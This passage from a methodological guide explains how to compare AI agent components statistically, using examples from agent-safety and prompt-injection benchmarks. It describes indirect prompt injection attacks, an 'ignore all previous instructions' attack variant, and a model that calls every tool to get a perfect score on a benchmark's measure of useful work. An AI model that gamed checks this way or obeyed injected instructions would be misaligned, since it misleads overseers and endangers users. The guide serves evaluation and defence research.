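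The p-value doesn't depend on the number of ties. The office team has 50 ties and no discordant pairs, so its p-value is 1, and it would still be 1 with 5,000 ties. Six discordant pairs in one direction give p = 0.031 whether the team ran ten instances or 10,000, although the difference is 60 percentage points in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The team should therefore report the size of the difference along with the p-value.

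The same net gain can also have very different p-values. In Hong and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, the rules raised the number of completed tasks by six. Under McNemar's test, a net gain of six has a p-value of 0.03 if the component gains six tasks and loses none, but 0.18 if it gains ten and loses four. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan found equal success rates, with each agent succeeding on exactly one instance where the other failed.

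This is why shared random numbers can help even though they create ties. With 120 instances and the earlier example's pass probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95, independent sampling would typically give about 11 discordant pairs favoring the better arm and 5 favoring the worse, with a p-value of 0.21. Fully shared sampling would typically give about 6 favoring the better arm and none favoring the worse, with a p-value of 0.03.

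The test also assumes that the discordant pairs are independent. If the memory helps in two office scenarios and the team runs each with five seeds that change nothing, it will count ten discordant pairs and calculate a p-value of 0.002. Only two of those pairs are independent, and two pairs give a p-value of 0.5.

### Recording each activation

Dai and Wang tested a coding agent with and without written guardrails on the same 100 tasks, and their results show that a team can learn from individual runs as well as totals. Abnormal behaviour appeared only without the guardrails on 41 tasks and only with them on three. The other 56 tasks were ties, with abnormal behaviour in both arms on 33 and in neither on 23. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about two in a billion for this split. Dai and Wang used a different paired test and got a p-value below 0.001. Their test also treated the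 task as the unit, because the three runs of each task are related.

Three reviewers then judged what the guardrails had changed in each of the 300 guarded runs. They found that safety improved in 129 runs, although the agent also lost some legitimate work in 29 of these. In 32 other runs the guardrails only did harm. The agent lost legitimate work in 25 of them, behaved less safely in six, and did both in one. Subtracting the seven safety losses leaves a net improvement in 122 runs. The number of abnormal runs fell by 127, from 207 to 80, so the reviewers' judgements account for nearly all of the measured improvement.

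The agent completed all the feasible legitimate work in 49% of runs without the guardrails and 42% with them, a null result (95% confidence interval from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, p = 0.199). Yet the reviewers found 55 runs in which the guardrails had caused the agent to leave legitimate work undone.

Dai and Wang also recorded which groups of guardrails the agent activated. The group for running commands and recovering from errors was the most active and had 120 beneficial effects. Most adverse effects came from the groups for writing reports and for finding the right files, so a developer would know which rules to revise first.

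These attributions are less certain than the totals. The guardrail text appeared in the transcripts, so the reviewers knew which agent's run they were reading. They also counted a safety gain when the guardrails prevented an abnormal action that the plain agent had taken. But the plain agent doesn't behave the same way every time, so some of the 129 gains may be runs that would have gone well without the guardrails.

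The office team could automatically keep a simpler log of each time the memory returned a note and what the agent planned to do before and after reading it. If the memory returned no notes in 50 runs, the test gave it no chance to help. If it returned 15 notes and the agent never changed its plan, the team should check whether the notes were useful and whether the agent followed them.

### Gains from repeating the same instances

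Reusing instances can also make a component look better than it is. Suppose the office agent deletes the only copy of the contract and the memory stores the note "the file in the Archive folder is the only copy". The agent will probably pass when it repeats that scenario, but the note won't help with a different file in another folder. Both arms face the same instance, but only the arm with memory has information from an earlier attempt.

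*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), a system for responding to agents' mistakes, resembles the office agent's memory. After each step, an agent using AIR checks whether it has caused an incident. If so, it repairs the damage where it can and writes a rule to block similar plans in future. For example, after copying a system password file into an unprotected folder, it might write a rule against copying files from system directories into users' folders.

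To test the rules, Xiao and colleagues sampled 100 risky tasks for a code agent and ran them in three rounds. The agent started the first round with no rules and wrote some from its incidents. It used those rules in the second round, adding to them or revising them after any new incidents, and used the updated set in the third. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0. On another 100 tasks, an agent in a simulated household went from 67 incidents to 5 and then 2, and on 50 tasks, an agent operating a web browser went from 8 to 1 and then 0.

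As Xiao and colleagues describe the procedure, all three rounds used the same sampled tasks, so the agent was tested on the tasks from which it had written its rules. The fall in incidents is unlikely to be random variation, since rerunning all 100 tasks without rules should produce about 54 incidents again. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rules prevent repeats of known incidents. It is much weaker evidence that they prevent new ones, though the paper concludes that the rules generalise beyond individual tasks.

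The code agent finished with only nine rules, so many of them must have covered several tasks, which suggests some breadth. However, Xiao and colleagues note that tasks within each of this dataset's risk categories are very similar, so a rule could cover many of them without applying to other kinds of risk. A rule that blocked too much would also reduce incidents. The household and browser agents had no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but Xiao and colleagues report no such test for the code agent.

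Dai and Wang avoided this problem by setting aside 100 test tasks before they wrote any guardrails, then using 282 other tasks to write them. Their remaining 26.7% of abnormal runs is not directly comparable with AIR's zero, because the agents and tasks differ, but it measures performance on tasks they had not used to write the guardrails.

### From memorised games to randomised layouts

Researchers met the same problem in the 2010s, when they tested learning agents on Atari video games. The games were deterministic, so the same sequence of button presses from the same starting point always gave the same result. An algorithm called the Brute could search for a high-scoring sequence and replay it without looking at the screen. In 2018, Machado and colleagues recommended "sticky actions". At each step, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the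 new one. A memorised sequence soon goes wrong, so the agent has to respond to what is happening in the game.

Early safety benchmarks were also small and mostly fixed. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) had eight simple grid environments, each designed to illustrate a problem such as harmful side effects or resistance to being switched off. They were useful for demonstrating these failures, but an agent could learn the layout of a particular grid without learning a safer way to act. OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) randomised the positions of its simulated robots' goals and hazards at the start of each episode, so an agent could not succeed by memorising one route.

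Researchers now mostly test language-model agents, often on written tasks in prepared software environments. Xiao and colleagues used RedCode, which has more than 4,000 risky coding tasks, along with SafeAgentBench for household tasks and RiOSWorld for computer use. Dai and Wang started every run in a fresh container with the same copy of a code repository. The model's sampling varies the sequence of actions in these tests, much as sticky actions did, but it doesn't change where the files are. An agent whose memory stores facts in words can still benefit from having seen a layout before, so testing whether it has learned anything more general requires new layouts or tasks.

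## How many tasks, seeds and repeats does a comparison need?

Before testing, the office team could have calculated how many runs it needed. It would have had to choose the smallest difference that mattered, the risk it would accept of declaring a difference where none existed, and the power it wanted. Researchers usually set the risk at 5% and the power at 80%.

### The calculation for two pass rates

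Suppose the plain agent passes with probability p_A and the agent with the memory with probability p_B, and each runs once on n independent tasks of its own. A pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p), so the standard error of the difference between the two observed pass rates is

SE = √( [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / n )

For a p-value below 0.05, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time, and the power would be only 50%. Reaching 80% takes a true difference another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting p_B − p_A equal to 2.80 SE and solving for n gives the number of tasks per arm:

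n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_A)²

The constant, 7.85, is the square of 2.80 before that value is rounded. If the plain agent passes 90% of tasks and the memory raises this to 95%, the variances are 0.09 and 0.0475, which sum to 0.1375. Multiplying this by 7.85 and dividing by the squared difference in pass rates, 0.05², gives 432 tasks per arm, or 864 in total. With only 50 independent tasks per arm, the power would be about 16%, so the team would miss this improvement roughly five times in six.

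The formula divides by the square of the difference, so the number of tasks needed rises quickly as the improvement gets smaller. Detecting an improvement from 90% to 92.5% takes about 2,000 tasks per arm.

### What pairing saves

These figures assume that each arm gets its own tasks. When both arms run the same tasks, the variance of a paired difference from the previous section takes its place. For pass-or-fail results, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, writes it as

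p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2r √( p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B) )

If the two arms' results have a correlation r of 0.5, distinguishing a 90% rate from a 95% rate takes 227 tasks. Each arm runs every task, so the comparison takes 454 runs, instead of the 864 needed with independent arms.

Because the arms have different pass rates, the correlation can be at most 0.69, which it reaches if the memory never turns a pass into a failure. Every discordant pair is then a task that only the agent with memory passes, and the exact McNemar test needs at least six such pairs to give a significant result. To have an 80% chance of getting six, the team must run enough tasks to expect about eight. The number of tasks required is roughly 8 divided by the improvement in pass rate, so a 5-point improvement needs about 160 tasks (8 / 0.05), whatever the baseline's pass rate.

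| Pass rate without and with the component | Tasks per arm, separate tasks | Shared tasks, if the component never causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 157 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 | 157 |
| 90% and 92.5% | 2,000 | 315 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,670 | 1,580 |

Real comparisons usually fall between the two columns. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the required number of questions by a factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). Still, 11 of the 40 gaps were too small to detect with 80% power using the leaderboard's questions. One pair differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, and the p-value was 0.049 or 0.054 depending on the version of McNemar's test.

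Kotawala also warns against calculating a sample size from one arm's variance and multiplying it by 1 − r. This leaves out the other arm's variance. To tell 60% from 65% with r = 0.3, it gives 515 tasks, but the correct number is 1,028.

Teams often have to use an existing benchmark of fixed size. They can then turn the calculation round and find the smallest difference they have an 80% chance of detecting. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, does this from the share of questions on which the arms disagree, d:

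minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.80 × √(d / n)

The result depends on which two arms a team compares as well as on the number of questions. In the audit, adding evidence changed whether the answer was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, while choosing different video frames did so on more. A 3.0-point gain from added evidence was therefore more convincing than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection on the same number of questions.

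### One game in 134

*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of memory in otherwise identical agents. One of its benchmarks was the standard set of 134 games from ALFWorld, in which an agent does household chores in a text game. Each game is worth 0.75 percentage points. Another benchmark had 148 difficult coding tasks, each worth 0.68 points. A three-point gap on either benchmark is therefore only about four games or tasks.

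With Qwen3-32B, the agent won the most ALFWorld games, 43 (32.1%), using a memory that distils past attempts into written strategies. It won 37 (27.6%) with a memory that searches stored records by meaning, and 29 (21.6%) with one that searches them by keyword.

Huang and colleagues bootstrapped their confidence intervals by recalculating the score on many random draws of 134 games from the original 134, with repeats allowed. The 95% interval was 24.6% to 40.3% for written strategies and 14.9% to 29.1% for keyword search. These intervals overlap, but the exact McNemar test, which compares the two memories game by game, gave a p-value of 0.016. With a lead of 14 games, this p-value implies that only the strategy memory won 22 of the games and only keyword search won 8.

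This is the only ALFWorld difference for which they report a test. They make no claim about the six-game lead of written strategies over search by meaning, because the lead is 4.5 points and the intervals extend seven or eight points on either side. A paired test is stricter than comparing intervals by eye, but it probably would not have found this lead significant either. The p-value would be 0.03 if the two memories differed on only six games and written strategies won them all, but 0.07 if written strategies won seven and lost one. If these two memories disagreed as often as the pair that Huang and colleagues tested, detecting a 4.5-point gap with 80% power would take about 870 games.

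The significant result, with a p-value of 0.016, also needs some caution. Ten of the memories could run on ALFWorld with this model, which makes 45 possible pairs. Even if there were no real differences, about two of those pairs could have p-values below 0.05. The result is good evidence if the researchers chose the comparison in advance, but it would not be significant after correcting for all 45 pairs.

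Huang and colleagues also reran their agents at temperature 0. Keyword search gave identical results, while most other memories' scores changed by up to 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale. They advise against ranking memories whose scores differ by less than that, such as 0.478 and 0.480 on 300 questions about long conversations. The choice of questions adds uncertainty, with a standard error of about 0.03 for 300 questions and a pass rate near one half.

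On a supplementary set of 40 mathematics tasks, an agent given its full history solved nine and the benchmark's own memory baseline solved six. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the lead is 7.5 points. Even if the full-history agent solved every task the baseline did, the two would differ on only three tasks, which gives a p-value of 0.25. Huang and colleagues describe these rankings without claiming a difference.

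### The smallest result a suite can register

Because the exact McNemar test requires at least six discordant pairs, an improvement of fewer than six tasks cannot be significant. Six tasks is 4.5 percentage points on a benchmark of 134 games and 12 points on one of 50 tasks.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) adds a check that teams can make before building or running the component. A component that only replaces wrong answers cannot create more discordant pairs than the baseline has errors. In a set of 60 arithmetic problems, Sethi's component could reach only four errors, so even a perfect version would have produced a null result. Sethi worked this out only after running the experiment.

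The number of tasks partly explains the mixed results that Hong and colleagues got when they added rules to their agents. With GPT-4o, their 12-point gain on 50 airline tasks was not significant. With GPT-5, they gained 13 points on 100 in-car assistant tasks and 8 points on 300 medical-record tasks, both with p-values below 0.01. The 8-point gain was significant because it came from six times as many tasks as the 12-point gain.

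The same arithmetic applies to scores that aren't pass or fail, with the standard error taken from the data. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) describes a pilot test of how well stored memories carry over between language models. On 172 items, a step that clarified ambiguous memories changed one score by 0.009 (95% interval −0.014 to 0.033). The pilot had 80% power only for changes of about 0.033 or more. Detecting a change of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as much data, by the paper's estimate, so the result fits a small effect at least as well as no effect.

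A small suite also exaggerates the differences it detects. On ALFWorld, if agents with two different memory components get different outcomes on 30 of 134 games, the gap in success rate must reach about 8 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 4.5 points, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by a factor of at least 1.8. A second team that plans an experiment around the published gap will use too few tasks.

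### A lead that came from one task

In a benchmark with few tasks, one unusual run can determine the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks built from a software project's past changes. One configuration led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole lead came from one task, on which it scored 0.300 higher, and it scored slightly lower on the other four combined.

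Jarmak then ran every task three more times with each configuration. On the task that had produced the lead, both configurations scored 0.800 every time. The original gap had come from one unusually low score by the other configuration. The average lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. Jarmak averaged the three repeats of each task before calculating this interval, so it uses five paired differences, not fifteen. The conclusion covers only those five tasks.

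Similarly, Sethi found that six methods for checking or revising a model's answers to the 60 arithmetic problems all had their gains on the same problem. It was also the only problem that the model answered differently when sent the same request repeatedly at temperature 0. Three of the methods never replaced an answer on any problem, so their gains could only have come from this variation.

Both errors are easy to catch if the team keeps its results for each task, because it can then remove one task at a time and recalculate the difference. If the lead disappears without one of the tasks, the team should rerun that task several times before trying to explain the lead by the component.

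### More tasks or more repeats?

Cost keeps benchmark suites small. Hong and colleagues paid 80 dollars for one benchmark run, so testing two arms five times each would cost 800 dollars for a single model. Huang and colleagues note that an ALFWorld game can take 50 steps and that every coding task requires running tests, so researchers usually work with hundreds of tasks rather than thousands. Somebody also has to write each new task and check that it has a valid solution. Repeating an existing task avoids that work but may add little information.

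Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how little. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each, for a total of 15,840 runs. If a benchmark has N problems and a model runs each one R times, the variance of its score is

(σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N

Here σ_b² is the variation in difficulty between problems, and μ_w is the average variation between runs of the same problem. Adding problems shrinks both terms, while repeating runs shrinks only μ_w / R.

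Unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29%. Repeats helped so little because, on about 80% of problems, the models got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and they expect repeats to matter more at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty.

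They also work out the best number of repeats when problems and runs have different costs. If a new problem costs c_p and a run costs c_g, it is

R* = √( μ_w c_p / (σ_b² c_g) )

On the benchmark Zhou and colleagues used, the best number of runs per problem was about 0.53 × √(c_p / c_g), where c_p is the cost of creating and checking a problem and c_g is the cost of one run. If a problem costs as much as 88 runs, the best number is five. If it costs less than about 3.5 runs, it is better to run each problem once and spend the rest of the budget on new problems. Whatever the costs, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, because one run per problem cannot show how much results vary between runs.

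Their limit of 14% applies to the score of a single model. Repeats help more in a paired comparison, as Wang's results showed, because variation between runs makes up a larger share of the uncertainty that remains after pairing. Jarmak cites a worked example by Miller in which sampling more answers per question reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

### Separating seeds, maps and evaluation noise

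Some comparisons have a third source of variation, because researchers train the agents themselves and each training run produces a different agent. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured all three sources in one experiment. The task takes place on a seven-by-seven grid containing a red ball and a green key. The agent sees only a five-by-five area in front of it and has 32 steps to pick up the ball, with a higher reward for picking it up sooner. A "map" is one arrangement of the walls, the objects and the agent's starting position.

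Reveron-Fonseca trained two agents with the same 30 seeds, which set their initial weights and the order of the training maps. The MLP agent is a small neural network that chooses each action from its current view alone. The LSTM agent has a similar network plus an internal state that it carries from one step to the next, so it can retain information from earlier views. After training, each agent played once on each of 64 test maps, then three more times with new random numbers for choosing its actions.

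The LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of the test maps and the MLP on 58.9%. The LSTM was ahead on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other, and the 95% interval for the average gap of 25.1 points was 20.8 to 29.5. (The second part of the paper examines whether memory explains this gap.)

Reveron-Fonseca then split the variation in results into variance components, each of which is the variance due to one source. The model for the result with seed s on map m in evaluation r is

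result = overall average + effect of seed s + effect of map m + effect of that seed on that map + noise

The seed effect reflects that some training runs produce better agents than others. The map effect reflects that some maps are harder for all agents. The combined term covers agents that happen to do well on a particular map. Noise is the variation in results when the same trained agent plays the same map again.

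Comparing averages at each level separates these components. If replaying one agent on one map gives different results, the cause must be noise. If the average scores of two seeds differ by more than noise and the choice of maps can explain, the rest must come from training. With n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r evaluations of each agent on each map, the variance of the average result is

σ²_seed / n_s + σ²_seed×map / (n_s n_m) + σ²_noise / (n_s n_m n_r) + σ²_map / n_m

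The last term applies only to claims about new maps, and it is the only term that more seeds don't reduce. More maps reduce every term except the first, which comes from differences between training runs. More evaluations reduce only the noise.

A paired comparison on the fixed set of maps needs 7.85 × V / δ² seeds for 80% power, where δ is the true gap between the two agents and V is the variance of the gap measured with one seed. The published figures imply that V is about 0.0134, a standard deviation of 11.6 points. Detecting a gap of 5 points then takes 43 seeds, a gap of 10 points takes 11, and a gap of 20 points takes three.

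The figure of three is too optimistic because the formula uses a normal approximation, which works poorly with so few seeds. In a t-test on three pairs, the observed gap must be at least 4.3 standard errors to be significant, and a true gap of 20 points is only about 3.0 standard errors. The figures for 5 and 10 points are more reliable.

Evaluation noise made up only 25% of V, so playing every map three times reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36. Training more agents was the only way to reduce most of the uncertainty.

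### A yes-or-no verdict can be mostly noise

Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent "acquired" the task during training. Every 10,000 steps, the agent played once on each of 32 separate maps. It counted as having acquired the task if it succeeded on at least 75% of the maps in two checks in a row and had improved enough on both its starting score and random play. Of the 30 LSTM agents, 26 acquired the task, while none of the MLP agents did.

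For the LSTM, 76% of the variation in whether agents met the 75% pass mark was evaluation noise. When the 30 saved agents replayed the same maps with new random numbers, the verdict changed for 8 of them. With 32 maps, one game changes an agent's score by about 3 percentage points, so an agent whose true rate is close to 75% can pass or fail by luck. A pass-or-fail verdict also treats an agent at 74% the same as one at 30%.

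Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that acquire the task would take 93 seeds, compared with 11 for a 10-point difference in final success. Repeating evaluations helps much more when measuring acquisition, where three evaluations per agent reduce the number of seeds needed from 93 to 46. The 76% estimate is uncertain because the interval for the seed component includes zero.

Safety benchmarks often use similar scoring, such as failing an agent that breaks any rule during a long task. This pass-or-fail result may be right for deciding whether to release the agent. To compare two arms, a team can also keep the underlying counts, such as violations or attempted unsafe actions.

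### The same panel or new instances?

A comparison on a fixed set of instances can support a claim about those instances or about others like them, but the second claim needs more evidence. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that estimating the gap between the two agents to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes 21 seeds for the 64 test maps alone and 178 for new maps of the same kind.

The difference comes from the map term. The LSTM's advantage is larger on some maps than on others. That variation adds no uncertainty to a claim about only these 64 maps, but if the claim covers maps in general, the 64 are a sample, and another 64 might have given a different average gap. Training more agents doesn't reduce this uncertainty. For the MLP's own success rate, the map term alone gives an interval of more than 7 points on either side, so no number of seeds could narrow it to 5.

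By the same formula, doubling the test set to 128 maps would reduce the number of seeds needed from 178 to fewer than 40. This would take much less computing overall, because testing a trained agent on another 64 maps takes far less than training another agent.

All of these numbers come from a preprint by a single author, who used one task, one training method and two small networks. Reveron-Fonseca states that the components are specific to this setting, so another team should use the formula with components estimated in its own pilot, rather than adopt 11 or 43 as a general rule. The whole first part took about six and a half hours on one laptop, which made 30 seeds feasible, but few teams that test large language models can afford that many.

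For the office agent, the scenarios correspond to maps, and repeated runs correspond to evaluations. The closest equivalent to a training seed is the collection of past failures in the memory. To claim that this kind of memory helps, and not just this one collection, the team would have to build and test several collections.

Counting every run as an independent result is wrong whether the claim is about new problems or only about the fixed set. When Zhou and colleagues pooled each model's 495 runs this way, the interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems. For the fixed set of 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as it should be, because pooling treated differences in difficulty as random variation.

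Huang and colleagues found a statistically significant gain that almost disappeared on new conversations. They trained a program to choose the best memory for each question, using 1,986 questions about ten long conversations. When they split the questions at random into training and test sets, the program answered 67.1% correctly, compared with 64.8% for the best single memory. It was right on 223 questions that the single memory got wrong, and wrong on 179 that the single memory got right (p = 0.032). However, the program had trained on other questions about the same conversations. When they tested it only on conversations it had never seen, the gain fell to 0.1 points (p = 0.96).

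A component also has to be tested on several models, because it can help one model much more than another, as AGrail's memory did. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines a similar problem with scaffolds, using 29,923 results from 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. When researchers compare models under identical conditions, anything that shifts all models equally, such as a hard task, cancels out. A scaffold that helps one model more than another still biases the comparison, and researchers can average out that bias only by testing more scaffolds, not by adding tasks.

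## How do ceilings and floors hide a difference?

Smaller improvements take more tasks to detect, and the baseline's score limits how large an improvement can be. If the plain office agent passes 98% of tasks, even a perfect memory can add only 2 points. This gap between the baseline's score and the highest possible score is called headroom. Scores bunch together at the top of a scale, called the ceiling, because they can't go higher, and at the bottom, called the floor, because they can't go lower.

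### The cost of a strong baseline

Suppose a component prevents half of an agent's failures. If the plain agent fails half the time, the component raises the pass rate from 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 points. If the plain agent fails 2% of the time, the same component adds only 1 point. With failure rates of f and f/2, the sample-size formula from the previous section simplifies to

n = 7.85 × (6/f − 5)

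tasks per arm. The first comparison needs 55 tasks per arm and the second about 2,300.

| Failure rate without and with the component | Tasks per arm, separate tasks | Shared tasks, if the component never causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 | 31 |
| 20% and 10% | 196 | 78 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 903 | 315 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 | 790 |

With separate tasks, the plain agent would fail about 27 tasks in the smallest of these experiments and about 46 in the largest. The component's effect can show only in those failures, so a team with a reliable agent has to run a great many tasks to get enough failures.

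A 5-point gap is easier to detect near the ceiling because pass-or-fail results vary less there, which is why distinguishing 90% from 95% took fewer tasks than distinguishing 50% from 55% in the previous section's table. But a component must remove half of all failures to gain 5 points at 90%, and only a tenth of them to gain 5 points at 50%.

### How much information an easy task gives

Designers of school and aptitude tests use a method called item response theory to choose questions. An item is a single question, or here a task. The method gives each agent an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The probability that the agent passes is

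p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An agent whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. The discrimination determines how quickly the pass rate rises with ability. Differentiating p with respect to θ gives a slope of a·p(1 − p), and a pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p). The information that an item gives about ability is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

information = [a·p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = a²p(1 − p)

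The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total. With a = 1, an item gives the most information, 0.25, when the agent passes it half the time. At a pass rate of 98%, an item gives 0.0196, so it takes about 13 such items to match one that the agent passes half the time.

A change in ability barely changes the pass rate on an easy item. If a component raises ability by one unit, the pass rate on a medium item goes from 50% to 73%, but on an easy item it goes from 98% to 99.3%. An item that every agent always passes, or always fails, gives almost no information about which agent is better.

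Suppose the office agent has a 99% chance of passing each run. Even if the runs are independent, we learn about as much about its ability from 50 of them as from two runs of a scenario it passes half the time.

A medium pass rate isn't enough, because the task must also discriminate between agents. If a faulty checker passes half of all runs at random, the pass rate p is 0.5 but the discrimination a is 0, so the task gives no information.

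A test at the ceiling can still reveal that a component does serious harm, though it cannot reveal a benefit. If the notes in the office agent's memory had confused it enough to make it fail a fifth of its runs, 50 independent runs would almost certainly have included a failure.

### What a count of zero allows

Many safety benchmarks count violations, so the best possible result is zero. If an agent commits a violation with probability v in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for v gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

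v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n. For the office team, it gives the same limits as before, 5.8% if the 50 clean runs are independent and 26% if they are copies of ten runs.

These limits apply to each arm separately. Even with independent runs, the memory could prevent or cause 58 violations per 1,000 tasks, and the test would still have a 5% chance of ending with 50 passes in each arm.

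A zero in one arm is much more informative when the other arm has many violations. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested network-management agents against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a support ticket or a log. When the software ran whatever tool the model chose, the agent took an unsafe action in 198 of 240 attack runs. The researchers then added a gate, ordinary code that checks each high-impact change against trusted approval records, and the count fell to 0 of 240.

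Shayoni and colleagues report this zero with an upper bound of 1.58%, using the Wilson interval. That is slightly more cautious here than the formula above, which gives 1.24%. But the 240 runs consist of 80 scenarios, each tried with three models. If the three models always got the same result on a scenario, there would be only 80 independent results, and the formula would give 3.7%. None of these figures covers forged approval records, because the benchmark assumes attackers cannot change approval records.

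The experiment also included a cruder defence that blocked every configuration change. It reduced unsafe actions to 5%, but it also stopped all the approved changes, which the gate let through.

### Several defences near zero

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, with tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging program Slack. Its attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a simple output filter, the "Sanitizer", on AgentDojo's 949 attack cases. The filter is a language model that reads what each tool returns, deletes any instructions unrelated to the user's request, and passes the rest to the agent. With GPT-4o as the agent, attack success fell from 57.7% to 0%.

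| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.69% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0.47% | not given | 68.7% |
| Melon | 0.95% | 68.0% | 32.9% |
| Melon-Aug | 1.27% | 76.3% | 52.5% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the last four rows from other researchers' published figures because they could not fully reproduce those results. The Sanitizer ties with CaMeL, a system that turns the user's request into a fixed program and controls where data can go. The other three defences are within 1.3 points of them, and differences in how each team ran the benchmark could explain gaps that small.

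The zeros are also less precise than they would be with 949 independent cases. AgentDojo creates its cases by combining user tasks with attackers' goals, and it has only 97 user tasks (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *AgentDyn*). If all the cases built on one user task ended the same way, zero successful attacks would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 3.0%, which is higher than the rate of any of the five defences.

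The security score therefore cannot rank these defences, but the share of completed tasks differs widely. Without attacks, the agent finished 74.1% of its tasks with the Sanitizer and 53.6% with CaMeL. The Sanitizer appears to lower completion by about 9 points compared with no defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined the nine tasks on which the agent did worse with the Sanitizer in at least two of three seeds. In two, the Sanitizer had deleted something the agent needed, while in the other seven the information was still there and the agent made a mistake.

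### Weak attacks and faulty scoring

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that it is too easy to reach zero on these benchmarks, because the attacks mostly rely on fixed phrases and conspicuous formatting that a language model can easily recognise. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, GPT-4o had little room to improve even without a defence, since the basic attacks succeeded only 8.3% of the time. An "enhanced" version, which adds an order to ignore all previous instructions, succeeded 3.8% of the time, perhaps because developers have trained recent models to resist such obvious commands. Detecting a defence that halved these rates would take about 530 independent cases per arm with the basic attacks and about 1,200 with the enhanced ones. Stronger attacks that adapt to the defence can reveal differences between systems that score nearly the same on the standard ones.

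They also found errors in how the benchmarks measure completed work. In some AgentDojo tasks, the attacker's text replaces information that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill it has to pay. No agent can complete such a task, so every defence scores zero on it. In another task, the agent must send someone a summary of an article, and the checker requires exactly one new message in that person's inbox, so an agent that sends the correct summary and a second message fails. Correcting such errors raised the undefended agent's completion rate under one type of attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

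Agent Security Bench, a third benchmark, had larger problems. It counted any use of an attacker-controlled tool as a successful attack, but it added those tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely, the attack success rate without a defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. On the original version, a defence could therefore lower the attack success rate by more than 60 points just by removing the tools the benchmark had added.

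Some of the attacker's tools are harmless, or return results that look harmless. The Sanitizer leaves these results alone, but the benchmark still counts each call as a successful attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues say this is why the Sanitizer's attack success rate was 16.3% on the original benchmark and not close to zero. If they are right, even a defence that stopped every harmful action would score above zero, so there is less room for improvement than a scale that ends at zero suggests.

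Agents can reach the ceiling on the benchmark's measure of useful work without doing the job. The measure checks only whether the agent called the expected tools, so a model that calls every available tool can get a perfect score. Llama 70B sometimes did this.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues developed the Sanitizer, so they have an interest in explaining away its remaining failures. But they measured the fall from 73.6% to 9.3% without any defence, so it doesn't depend on the Sanitizer.

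### When a harder benchmark creates a floor

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because defences could do well on AgentDojo by following a fixed plan and ignoring every instruction they encountered while carrying it out. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn do, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a shopping site might ask the agent to log in before paying, and an agent that ignores the request cannot finish the task.

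Some defences perform very differently on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. CaMeL had an attack success rate of 0% on AgentDyn, but it completed none of the tasks because it could not depart from its initial program. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to follow the user and not instructions in outside data, had an attack success rate of 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn.

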